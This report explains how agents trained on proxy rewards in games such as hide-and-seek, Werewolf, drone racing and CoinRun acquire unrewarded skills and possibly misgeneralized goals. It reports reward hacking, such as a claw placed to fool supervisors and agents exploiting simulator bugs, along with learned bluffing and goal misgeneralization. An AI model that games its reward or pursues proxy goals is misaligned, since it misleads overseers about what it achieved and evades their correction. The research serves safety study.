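# Goals learned by agents trained on proxy rewards in competitive and cooperative settings

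## Proxy rewards, skills and goals: the question and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a way of training AI systems in which developers score what a system does and adjust it so that its scores go up. Some abilities, such as planning and working out what somebody else believes, are hard to score, so developers who want them sometimes reward something simpler in a setting where those abilities help to earn it. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of researchers who put a group of agents (programs that observe and act) into a virtual world and reward them for gathering virtual food, which makes them compete. To get more food, the agents might develop theories of the simulated physics, invent ways of communicating, or form coalitions. The researchers care much more about these skills than about the food, which they reward because they can count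 it.

Ngo used this to make a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He considered the case where developers reach AGI by training many agents together, so that each agent's progress creates new problems for the others (an autocurriculum). He predicted that the agents' "most interesting and intelligent behaviour won't be directly incentivised" by their reward, because much of the pressure on them will come from one another. His precedent is human language, which evolved because it improved genetic fitness, the only thing evolution selected for. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) contrasts this with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained directly to produce text.

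The prediction depends on that route to AGI, and Ngo later analysed a different one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assumed that AGI would begin as a single large network trained on existing data, which developers would then refine with rewards based on human feedback. Researchers have since used games as a later stage of training for such networks. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, took language models that could already converse and trained them to win games in which players hide their roles. Much as in the food example, they did this because social intelligence is hard to score and wins are easy to score.

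### Policy, reward and return

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. At each time step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, the surroundings change, and the agent receives a number, the reward. In their textbook, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the return of an episode (one run from start to finish, lasting T steps) as the sum of its rewards:

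$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

If an agent gets one point per item of food and finds food at steps 3, 7 and 8, its return, the sum of its rewards, is 3. When a run has no fixed end, this sum could grow without limit, so developers multiply a reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, food ten steps away counts about 0.6 times as much as food now. Because luck affects any single run, developers train the agent to increase its expected return, the average over many runs.

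The agent learns by trial and error. In one common family of methods, policy-gradient algorithms, the network assigns a probability to each available action, the agent acts on those probabilities, and the algorithm then adjusts the network. REINFORCE, an early algorithm of this family, moves the network's parameters $\phi$ after each episode in the direction

$$\sum_t u_t \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \phi)$$

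Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t; \phi)$ is the policy's probability of taking the action it took at step t, and the gradient $\nabla_\phi$ is the change in parameters that would most increase that probability. The return from step t onward is $u_t$. Over many episodes, actions that tend to precede high returns become more probable than actions that precede low ones.

The return enters this formula only as a weight. Suppose an agent calls, a partner comes over, and together they collect food that neither could have collected alone. The update makes both the call and the steps towards the food more probable, although the reward has no term for calling. The update doesn't record why the call worked. An outcome reward comes only at the end of a game (say +1 for a win and –1 for a loss), so a single number weights every move that led there, including the irrelevant ones.

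### Two uses of a proxy reward

A proxy reward scores something easy to measure in place of what the designers want, which is hard to measure. Designers use such rewards for two different purposes.

Sometimes the proxy stands in for a result. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which human supervisors used feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it. This is reward hacking, which means gaining high reward by exploiting a gap between what the reward measures and what the designers want. Anyone who looks from another angle can see whether the claw is holding the ball, so the designers have a standard outside the reward.

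Virtual food serves the other purpose, which is to make the agents practise. It doesn't stand in for a result. The designers hope to take the intended skill (the ability they want training to produce) and use it elsewhere. The same is true of a win at Werewolf, one of the party games that He and colleagues used, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The alternative would be a skill reward, which is given for some measured sign of the skill itself. For social skill, developers have mostly obtained one by asking another language model to judge conversations, but He and colleagues object that such judges are expensive, noisy and open to reward hacking. A game doesn't need a judge of this kind, because its rules determine who won.

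The same reward can serve either of the two uses, depending on what the designers want. A company that sells a chess opponent wants it to win, while a laboratory that trains an agent on chess, hoping to improve its planning, might use the same +1 reward for a win.

Even when a reward serves only to build a skill, some failures are easy to recognize, because designers can at least ask whether training exercised that skill. For example, an agent that exploits a bug in the simulated physics to duplicate food earns reward without learning to plan. *Stratagem* (2026), which presents a method for training language models on games, raises a less obvious concern that self-play (training against copies of oneself) with end-of-game rewards can teach heuristics that are useful only in that game.

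These settings lack a standard for conduct. Suppose one forager bluffs a rival away from a food source, or drops an ally who has nothing left to offer. No person has lost anything, and the bluff may even be evidence of success, since it takes some grasp of what the rival believes. The problem is clearer in the hidden-role games, where one side wins by staying hidden and a player on that side who refused to mislead anyone would be playing badly. Ngo argued in *Multi-agent safety* that it isn't clear what "desirable" behaviour means in open-ended simulations, since the tasks there need not correspond to anything people care about. This complicates any safety method in which a supervisor penalises an agent's bad behaviour, because the supervisor first has to know which behaviour is bad.

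A designer could penalise any behaviour in the game that would be wrong in real life, including bluffing, but the agent would then lose some of the practice the game provides. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agent retains outside the game. It may only have become good at detecting and producing bluffs, or it may have learned to bluff whenever it can. The second outcome is a problem even if the agent's conduct in the game was harmless.

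### Competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive games

What agents can gain from one another depends on how the designers assign rewards. Albrecht and colleagues classify games by the relation between the players' rewards and give a small example of each class. In the tables below, agent 1 chooses a row and agent 2 simultaneously chooses a column. Each cell shows agent 1's reward followed by agent 2's.

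In a competitive, or zero-sum, game the rewards in every cell add up to zero. Rock-Paper-Scissors is the standard case:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | –1, 1 | 1, –1 |
| **Paper** | 1, –1 | 0, 0 | –1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | –1, 1 | 1, –1 | 0, 0 |

With two players, whatever one gains the other loses, so neither benefits from helping the other. Each can exploit any habit in the other's play. Play is stable only when both choose each action a third of the time.

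In a cooperative, or shared-reward, game all players receive the same reward. In this one, they score only if their choices match:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The players have no conflict of interest but can still do badly. If each picks at random, they average 5, half the maximum, and they need a convention or a signal to do better.

Mixed-motive games lie between these two: the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The textbook's term for the wider class is "general-sum", which places no restriction on how the rewards relate. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect:

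| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | –1, –1 | –5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, –5 | –3, –3 |

A player scores higher by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (0 rather than –1) or defects (–3 rather than –5). Yet if both defect, each gets –3, which is worse than the –1 each would get if both cooperated.

A game's rewards determine its class, so a game with the same map, food and available moves can be cooperative, mixed-motive or zero-sum. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging game with two scoring rules. Under the first, every agent gets a point whenever any agent collects an item, which makes the game cooperative. Under the second, only the agents that took part in collecting the item get a point, which makes the game mixed-motive. With two agents, a third rule that also took a point from the rival would make it zero-sum.

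Ngo described his foragers as competing, but in these terms their game is mixed-motive if they form coalitions because working together gets each member more food. Team games also combine cooperation and competition. In the hidden-role games of He and colleagues, four to six players form two teams. Teammates share the same result and the two teams have opposed results, so a single reward for winning reinforces both cooperation and deception in the same match.

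### Skill, behaviour and goal

These labels do not describe an agent's goals. Neither a shared reward nor a zero-sum reward determines whether an agent is friendly or hostile. This report distinguishes skills, behaviour and goals. A skill is something an agent can do, and its behaviour is what it does. A goal, in the sense that experiments can test, is an outcome that the agent's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change. For example, a forager may be able to form coalitions but never do so because food is plentiful. Another may form them constantly, but an observer could not tell from this alone whether it does so to get food or would continue even if coalitions brought none.

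Training alone cannot settle which goal an agent learns. If alliances always brought more food in training, "get food" and "get allies" required the same actions. Two policies that act alike in every training situation earn the same return, so return gives the update no basis for favoring either. Telling the goals apart requires a distinguishing situation, in which they require different actions, such as a world where working alone yields more food.

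Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training, boxes outnumbered keys, so an agent whose goal was to open boxes and one whose goal was to collect keys would both have picked up every key they could. When the experimenters then supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys, most of which it could not use. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If the agent had acted incompetently in the new rooms, it would have shown a lack of skill instead.

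In a weak sense, a neural network has a goal if describing it as having one helps predict its behaviour. For example, the description "it is after keys" is justified if it correctly predicts what an agent will do in rooms where nobody has yet tested it. Ngo and colleagues use a stronger notion, in which a policy has internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Some systems have identifiable parts that do this. PlaNet, an agent built in 2018, has one learned model that predicts where a sequence of actions would lead and another that estimates the reward along the way, and it picks its actions by comparing the estimates. Most policies are a single network without such labelled parts. Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far those networks plan towards goals implicitly, though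 they cite evidence that the necessary elements can arise.

The field has no agreed test for identifying an agent's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent that keeps failing may lack the skill rather than the goal, and an agent that behaves well may be pursuing some other goal. Experiments on behaviour could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent saw everything relevant, acted optimally and generalised perfectly, and if the experimenter were free to design its environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet those conditions.

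Their own experiment shows how much of a model's behaviour a good score can miss. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to steer through a small grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. They then removed the door, making the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off the best route were towards the key.

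The key can hardly be called a goal of that model, which left it alone in the other 83% of runs. The researchers did not train the model on these grids, so whatever drew it to the key must have come from its earlier training or from the prompt, which explained what keys do. They also decoded some of the model's upcoming moves from inside the network, and a rough map showing its position and the goal square. This is evidence that the network holds the information a planner would need. It is weaker evidence about what the model would pursue in other settings, which researchers still have to test by changing the circumstances and observing its behavior.

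Ngo's forager example raises three questions. How does rewarding agents for food or wins produce skills that aren't directly rewarded? Which goals do agents learn along with those skills, and does it matter whether they competed or cooperated? Can developers reward those skills directly, or change the training setting so that agents learn better goals? Ngo offered ideas on the last question in a series of posts, *Shaping safer goals*, and labelled them "speculative brainstorming".

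## How a simple game reward trains skills it never mentions

Ngo's foragers are rewarded only for food, and players in the hidden-role games of He and colleagues are rewarded only for winning. Those rules stay fixed throughout training, but the other players keep changing. An agent's winning strategy works until its opponents learn to counter it. The strategy then earns less reward, and training starts to favour whatever works against the counter. If this takes an ability that the old strategy didn't, the agent acquires it, even though the designers never rewarded it directly. The opponents then have a new strategy to counter, and the process can repeat.

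Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named this process an autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They begin with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. If a second player is added, with white stones and the right to capture, the game becomes essentially Go, which professionals spend their lives studying. The board and the aim have hardly changed, so almost all the difficulty comes from the opponent.

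Leibo and colleagues offered the idea as a hypothesis. They claimed only that interaction sometimes produces such a curriculum, and that its challenges may grow more complex under certain conditions. The hypothesis covers cooperation as well as competition, since solving one social task often creates another. For instance, foragers who have learned to collect large items together then have to decide how to divide them.

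### Why evenly matched opponents teach most

A small calculation shows why the opponent's level matters. Let d be the gap in skill between an agent and its opponent, and suppose that the agent wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Elo ratings, which rank chess players, rely on a curve of this kind. The benefit of a little more skill is the slope of the curve, which works out as p(1 – p):

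| Skill gap d | Chance of winning p | Gain from a little more skill, p(1 – p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

At d = 4, a small improvement raises an agent's win rate by about a fourteenth of what it would at parity. An agent that is far behind, at d = –4, wins 2% of its games, and a small improvement also barely raises its win rate.

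The same quantity, d, also determines how much an agent can learn from a batch of games. A policy-gradient update relies on the contrast between games that went well and games that went badly, so it needs some of each. An agent that wins 98 games in 100 has only two losses to contrast with its wins. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent, so d stays close to zero however good the agent becomes.

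Evenly matched players may have nothing left to learn, as when two people toss a coin or two competent players draw every game of noughts and crosses. The formula also treats skill as a single number, which it often isn't. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without getting any better. Developers often guard against such cycles by training an agent against many of its earlier versions as well as the latest one.

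### Hide-and-seek

By 2019, developers had used self-play to reach superhuman strength in several games, including backgammon and Go, but the abilities it produced there were abstract. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, built a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator to find out whether self-play would also produce skills with physical objects (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

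One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with random walls and rooms, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it. It could see other agents and objects only if they were within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocked the view. Each episode lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent received any reward during that period.

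After that, each hider received +1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight, and –1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty of 10 for going far outside the play area. No agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp.

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, making forts that the seekers could not see into. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to haul the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.

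The researchers expected the progression to end there, but it continued. After 380 million total episodes, seekers were bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing onto the box, and riding it to the fort. They could do this because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it wasn't on the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding on to it could move the box too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their fort.

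Teammates also learned to divide the work, with each hider often fetching its own box. Against seekers that rode boxes, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Teammates shared a reward, but it had no term for helping one another.

Some of what the agents learned had no practical use. Besides riding boxes, they exploited errors in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran out of the arena, shielding themselves with boxes. The last two of the six stages depend on an accident of the simulator's design that made box-riding possible. Box-riding advanced the autocurriculum as well as any other step, since it beat the existing defence and forced a new one, but it was worthless as practice for the physical world. The reward did not depend on whether a skill would work outside the simulator.

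Designers also had limited control over which skill appeared. In one variant, seekers scored by eating food and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

How far the agents got depended on the environment and the scale of training as well as the reward. Under the same scoring rule, they reached all six stages when walls, team sizes and object positions all varied randomly, but only two when each team had one agent, there were no walls and everything was in a fixed place. The standard training run took 132 million episodes and 34 hours of computing to reach the ramp defence, and runs that used much smaller batches of experience for each update never reached it.

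Baker and colleagues compared the game with curiosity-style rewards, which an agent gets for reaching situations it has rarely or never been in. One of these, count-based exploration, counts how often each situation occurs and gives larger rewards for rarer ones. When the researchers counted only the positions of boxes, the agent moved around and shifted boxes a great deal. When they counted everything the agent could observe, there were so many situations that nearly all were new, and the agent moved boxes much less. A second method, designed for such cases, did only slightly better. In the game, by contrast, no one had to specify which features of the world were interesting. The comparison used a crude measure, though, because it recorded how far things moved and not whether the movement was useful.

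A more demanding comparison used five tests outside the game. The researchers took agents from hide-and-seek, reset the last layer of their networks, and trained them on each new task alongside agents that had learned from curiosity and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tests:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point;
- locking four boxes in an order they had to discover;
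- placing boxes on marked sites.

They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at tracking how many boxes had moved out of sight to each side. On the remaining test, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final performance as agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer.

The shelter result is surprising because these agents had spent most of their training building shelters. Baker and colleagues called the differences overall "not drastic". They conjecture that the agents carried over useful ways of representing the scene but not the skills themselves, which were too entangled with the rest of the network to reuse. Developers who reward a game in order to use its skills elsewhere need the skills themselves to transfer.

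### Language models that play games

Later results show stronger transfer, mainly because the learners are now language models. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple trading game. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. Its only reward was +1, 0 or –1 at the end of each game. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which involve games.

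The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score only to 39.7%. Other models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. The large gains were all on base models. This is consistent with the games partly teaching models to use reasoning ability they had already picked up from text, but an average score can't distinguish this from learning to reason better.

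Liu and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that the opponent improved. Models that trained against a player making random moves did not improve at reasoning. Models that trained against a fixed language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, improved somewhat and then levelled off. A model trained this way won none of its games against Gemini after 16 training steps, 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier throughout training, and it ended with higher reasoning scores than the model trained against Gemini.

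The skill-gap formula explains the start of this comparison, because a model that never wins has almost nothing to learn from, but it doesn't explain the end. At a win rate of 62.5%, p(1 – p) is 0.234, or 94% of its maximum, so the fixed opponent was still providing close games when progress stalled. Liu and colleagues infer that the model had found weaknesses specific to Gemini and was exploiting them. If so, for a model to keep improving, its opponent has to change as well as be evenly matched.

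An outcome reward can also remove a skill that isn't directly rewarded. In Liu and colleagues' games, the two sides have different chances of winning, since moving first helps in noughts and crosses. Their method therefore subtracts the average result for the same game and side from each result. Without this correction, the updates became too noisy to reliably reinforce useful reasoning, and the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning until they produced little more than a move. The models' scores on the reasoning benchmarks fell from about 44% to 40%.

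Three small games soon stop providing new problems, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had a language model invent more games. It wrote each game inside a fixed template whose scoring code it could not change. A second model then programmed the same game from the written rules alone, and the researchers discarded the game if the two versions ever gave different winners. This produced 26 new games and several hundred variants.

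Their training had two stages. A small model first imitated the play and written reasoning of a larger one, Qwen3-32B, which had played the games against itself. Then the small model trained by self-play. These are the average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | After imitating the larger model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
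| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in every row, and an autocurriculum plays no direct part in that stage for the small model. The imitated text also didn't need to come from games. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8 when it imitated the same larger model solving ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text, and Mistral-Nemo did clearly better with those problems (53.7) than with games (47.9). Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and this gain depended on a new way of estimating how well an agent should expect to do in a game it has rarely played. With the estimation method from *SPIRAL*, the 4B model gained only 0.2.

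This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, whose largest gains came on raw models that started self-play without an imitation stage and so probably had more room to improve. It does mean that developers with access to a stronger model currently get more from copying it than from self-play. Li and colleagues also found that, with the amount of training text fixed, the average after imitation rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23. This fits the lesson from hide-and-seek that agents learn more in a varied setting under the same reward.

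### Racing drones

Drone racing can directly test what an opponent adds to training, because a drone can also learn the track alone. Developers usually reward the drone at every moment for progress towards the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) instead rewarded it for being ahead. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race and small amounts for lighter contact and abrupt steering.

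A drone rewarded for winning but trained without an opponent flew more slowly than one rewarded for progress, averaging 5.29 seconds per lap on the simpler track against 4.76. When trained against an opponent, the drone rewarded for winning beat the progress-trained drone in all 50 simulated races on that track and in 42 of 50 on a harder one. The reward for winning was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from training against an opponent.

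The competing drones also learned to overtake and block, although the reward had no term for either. In one real race, a drone with a narrow lead flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. After an opponent crashed, the remaining drone slowed from an average of 5.9 metres per second to 5.3 and took a safer line. A drone would have reason to do this if it flew fast in order to win, but not if it simply flew as fast as it could.

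*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) claims that training drones by racing them against others makes them safer. Each drone trained against earlier versions of itself and a pool of 20 other policies. In simulated races with up to eight drones, those trained this way crashed in 23.3% of cases on average, compared with 78.0% for drones trained alone. In five one-against-one races against a five-time Swiss champion, the trained drone always finished, while the champion, trying to catch up, completed 53% of the distance on average.

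The reward here did cover collision avoidance, however. It penalised a drone for coming within 20 centimetres of another, with a penalty that grew with speed, and penalised it further for hitting one. Geles and colleagues describe the drones' caution as arising "without explicit safety constraints". That is true in that no rule forbade any manoeuvre, but the designers scored safety directly. When they raised the proximity penalty, the drones flew more slowly and finished more often. The drones trained alone also could not see their rivals, so it is unsurprising that they flew into them.

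A fairer comparison is with four drones that trained together and could see one another. They avoided their training partners almost perfectly by settling on complementary racing lines. But when Geles and colleagues raced each of them against copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the course on average. Drones from the varied pool completed about 90% in the same test. The incentive to avoid collisions therefore came from the reward, and competing against varied opponents taught the drones to avoid new opponents too.

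### Is reward enough?

Some researchers think this mechanism could in principle produce all of intelligence. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its related abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. One of its examples is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To do well, the squirrel needs to recognise good nuts, control its limbs, plan where to hide the nuts, and remember where they are. It also needs enough social intelligence to bluff about the hiding places so that other animals don't steal from them.

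On this view, what the reward is for hardly affects which skills an agent learns, provided the world is rich enough. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might start by learning to tell pebbles apart. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually run a company. Ngo's virtual food has the same role as the pebbles.

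Silver and colleagues claimed that reward would be enough to teach such skills, but they gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. In the experiments above, agents with the simplest rewards did learn tool use, teamwork and blocking. But hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of episodes to learn a handful of tricks, and they stopped at two stages when the arena was plain. Language models have so far learned much more from text and from stronger models than from self-play. This evidence doesn't refute the thesis, because its supporters can always reply that the world was too poor or the training too short, which also makes the thesis hard to test.

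In the best-known reply, *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accepted that agents can learn a great deal by maximising reward but disputed a different assumption, that a single number can serve as the reward in general. Animals and people pursue several things at once, such as food, safety and company, and their priorities shift with circumstances. Vamplew and colleagues argued that an agent should receive a separate score for each objective, so that it could learn about the trade-offs between them and adapt when priorities change. Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, noting that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

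A weighted combination of rewards fixes the balance between them before training. Geles and colleagues had to choose a weight for the racing drones' proximity penalty, which set how a drone balanced speed against safety. To get a different balance, they trained with a different weight. With separate scores, an agent could in principle learn several balances and switch between them. Vamplew and colleagues' more serious worry is that an agent that maximises one number will sacrifice anything the number omits, making it unsafe however able it is. This conflicts less with *Reward is Enough* than the two papers' titles suggest, because that paper is mainly about how abilities arise, and an agent could need every skill on the pebble collector's list and still care only about pebbles.

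### What a win rate measures

A game's score is a poor measure of whether agents have learned the skill its developers wanted to build. Both sides of a zero-sum game can improve without either side's reward changing. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. An Elo rating avoids part of the problem by showing whether agents beat their earlier versions. But as Baker and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't distinguish between agents that win with a new strategy and agents that have become better at an old one.

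The results of Liu and colleagues show that win rates can be misleading. The model whose win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5% learned less reasoning than the one whose win rate stayed near 50%. Win rates can also depend heavily on the opponent. Liu and colleagues trained one model only on the trading game and tested it on Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling a die. It won 1.1% of its games against models trained on the other two games and 98.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

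Looking at behaviour directly helps, but researchers must decide in advance what to look for. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, which showed when agents started using a new tool but not what they were doing with it. With language models, researchers can also read the reasoning. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label patterns in it and found that late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions. These figures show which habits appeared in both settings, but not whether training on games caused them or whether they led to correct answers.

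Tests outside the game are the most direct evidence, and they can contradict what the agents' play suggests. Baker and colleagues ran their five tests on agents from each of the six stages. Memory for places improved steadily, and last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents at returning to where they had started. First-stage agents were the best at keeping count of hidden boxes, an ability that then disappeared. On the two building tasks, first-stage agents did about as well as agents that had learned to build forts, move ramps and lock boxes, even though they had never used a tool.

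## How a useful behaviour can become a goal

In hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to lock boxes because locked boxes kept them out of sight. It is impossible to tell from their score whether they still lock boxes in order to hide or now lock any box they find. Their behaviour would differ only where locking boxes no longer helped them hide.

### What a training update strengthens

A toy policy shows how a policy-gradient update can turn a means into an end. Suppose a forager decides whether to approach a clearing using two weights, $w_f$ for visible food and $w_a$ for a visible ally. It approaches with probability

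$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_f x_f + w_a x_a)}}$$

where $x_f$ is 1 if it sees food and 0 if it doesn't, and $x_a$ is the same for an ally. After an approach that earns return u, REINFORCE changes the two weights in proportion to $u(1-p)x_f$ and $u(1-p)x_a$. If food and allies always appear together in training, these amounts are equal, so weights that start at zero grow in step.

If each weight reaches 2, the forager approaches a clearing with both food and an ally 98% of the time. In a new world where allies also stand in clearings without food, it approaches those clearings 88% of the time, as often as it approaches food with no ally nearby. The reward had no term for allies, but nothing in training distinguished them from food. If training had included a few clearings with an ally and no food, and wasted trips had been penalized, updates from those clearings would have lowered $w_a$ and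 left $w_f$ unchanged.

Real networks don't have one labelled weight per object, so it is harder to say what an update strengthens in them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He later corrected this, because it isn't true in general of policy-gradient methods, and wrote instead that training makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation. He still expects updates to build on what a network already does. For instance, an agent that runs away from wolves might learn to run away from large furry animals after being frightened by one bear.

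Many different goals would have led Ngo's foragers to collect the same food in training:

| What the forager might pursue | Why this brings food in training | Where it would act differently from a food-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Food | The reward counts food | – |
| Reward itself | The count rises with each item | It can raise the count without collecting food |
| Resources in general | Tools and territory make food easier to get | Extra tools no longer bring extra food |
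| Allies | Partners help to collect large items | Working alone brings more food |
| Winning | Food is scarce, so beating rivals means eating more | It can hold a rival back at a cost in food to itself |
| Obedience | A leader's instructions lead to food | The instructions lead away from food |
| No single goal, only a bundle of habits | Each habit worked where the agent learned it | The habits stop adding up to any one outcome |

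Training may not distinguish an agent that wants the rewarded outcome from one that wants the behaviour that produces it, even when the timing of the reward shows which is rewarded. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe a hypothetical button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with a reward that depends on the lamp. An observer could work out that the light is rewarded, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But training selects agents by what they do, and an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light both press the button as often as they can.

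### When the wrong goal costs almost nothing

Usually two goals will conflict occasionally in training. Suppose that food and allies call for different actions in 1% of episodes, and that pursuing allies costs 1 unit of return in each of those episodes. The average difference in return is

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01$$

If luck gives single-episode returns a standard deviation of 1, an average over 10,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.01, which is as large as the difference itself. The rare episodes push the policy towards food, but developers who stop training once returns level off could easily stop before this has much effect.

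*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It divides situations into two classes. In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing situation, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, when the agent is in use. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and $V^R(\pi; \Lambda)$ is the average return of policy π under the true goal R when situations come from the distribution Λ.

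Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it ends within ε of the best average return. Theorem 1 is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that meets this standard,

$$V^R(\pi; \Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon,$$

but in deployment is optimal for the proxy goal and does badly by the true one:

$$V^R(\pi; \Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C$$

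The proof follows the arithmetic above. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists but not that training would find it, though experimenters had already shown that training can find one.

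### CoinRun and the unused keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

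Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. Agents trained only with the coin at the end still missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. So the coin may have influenced them slightly, though far too little to count as their goal.

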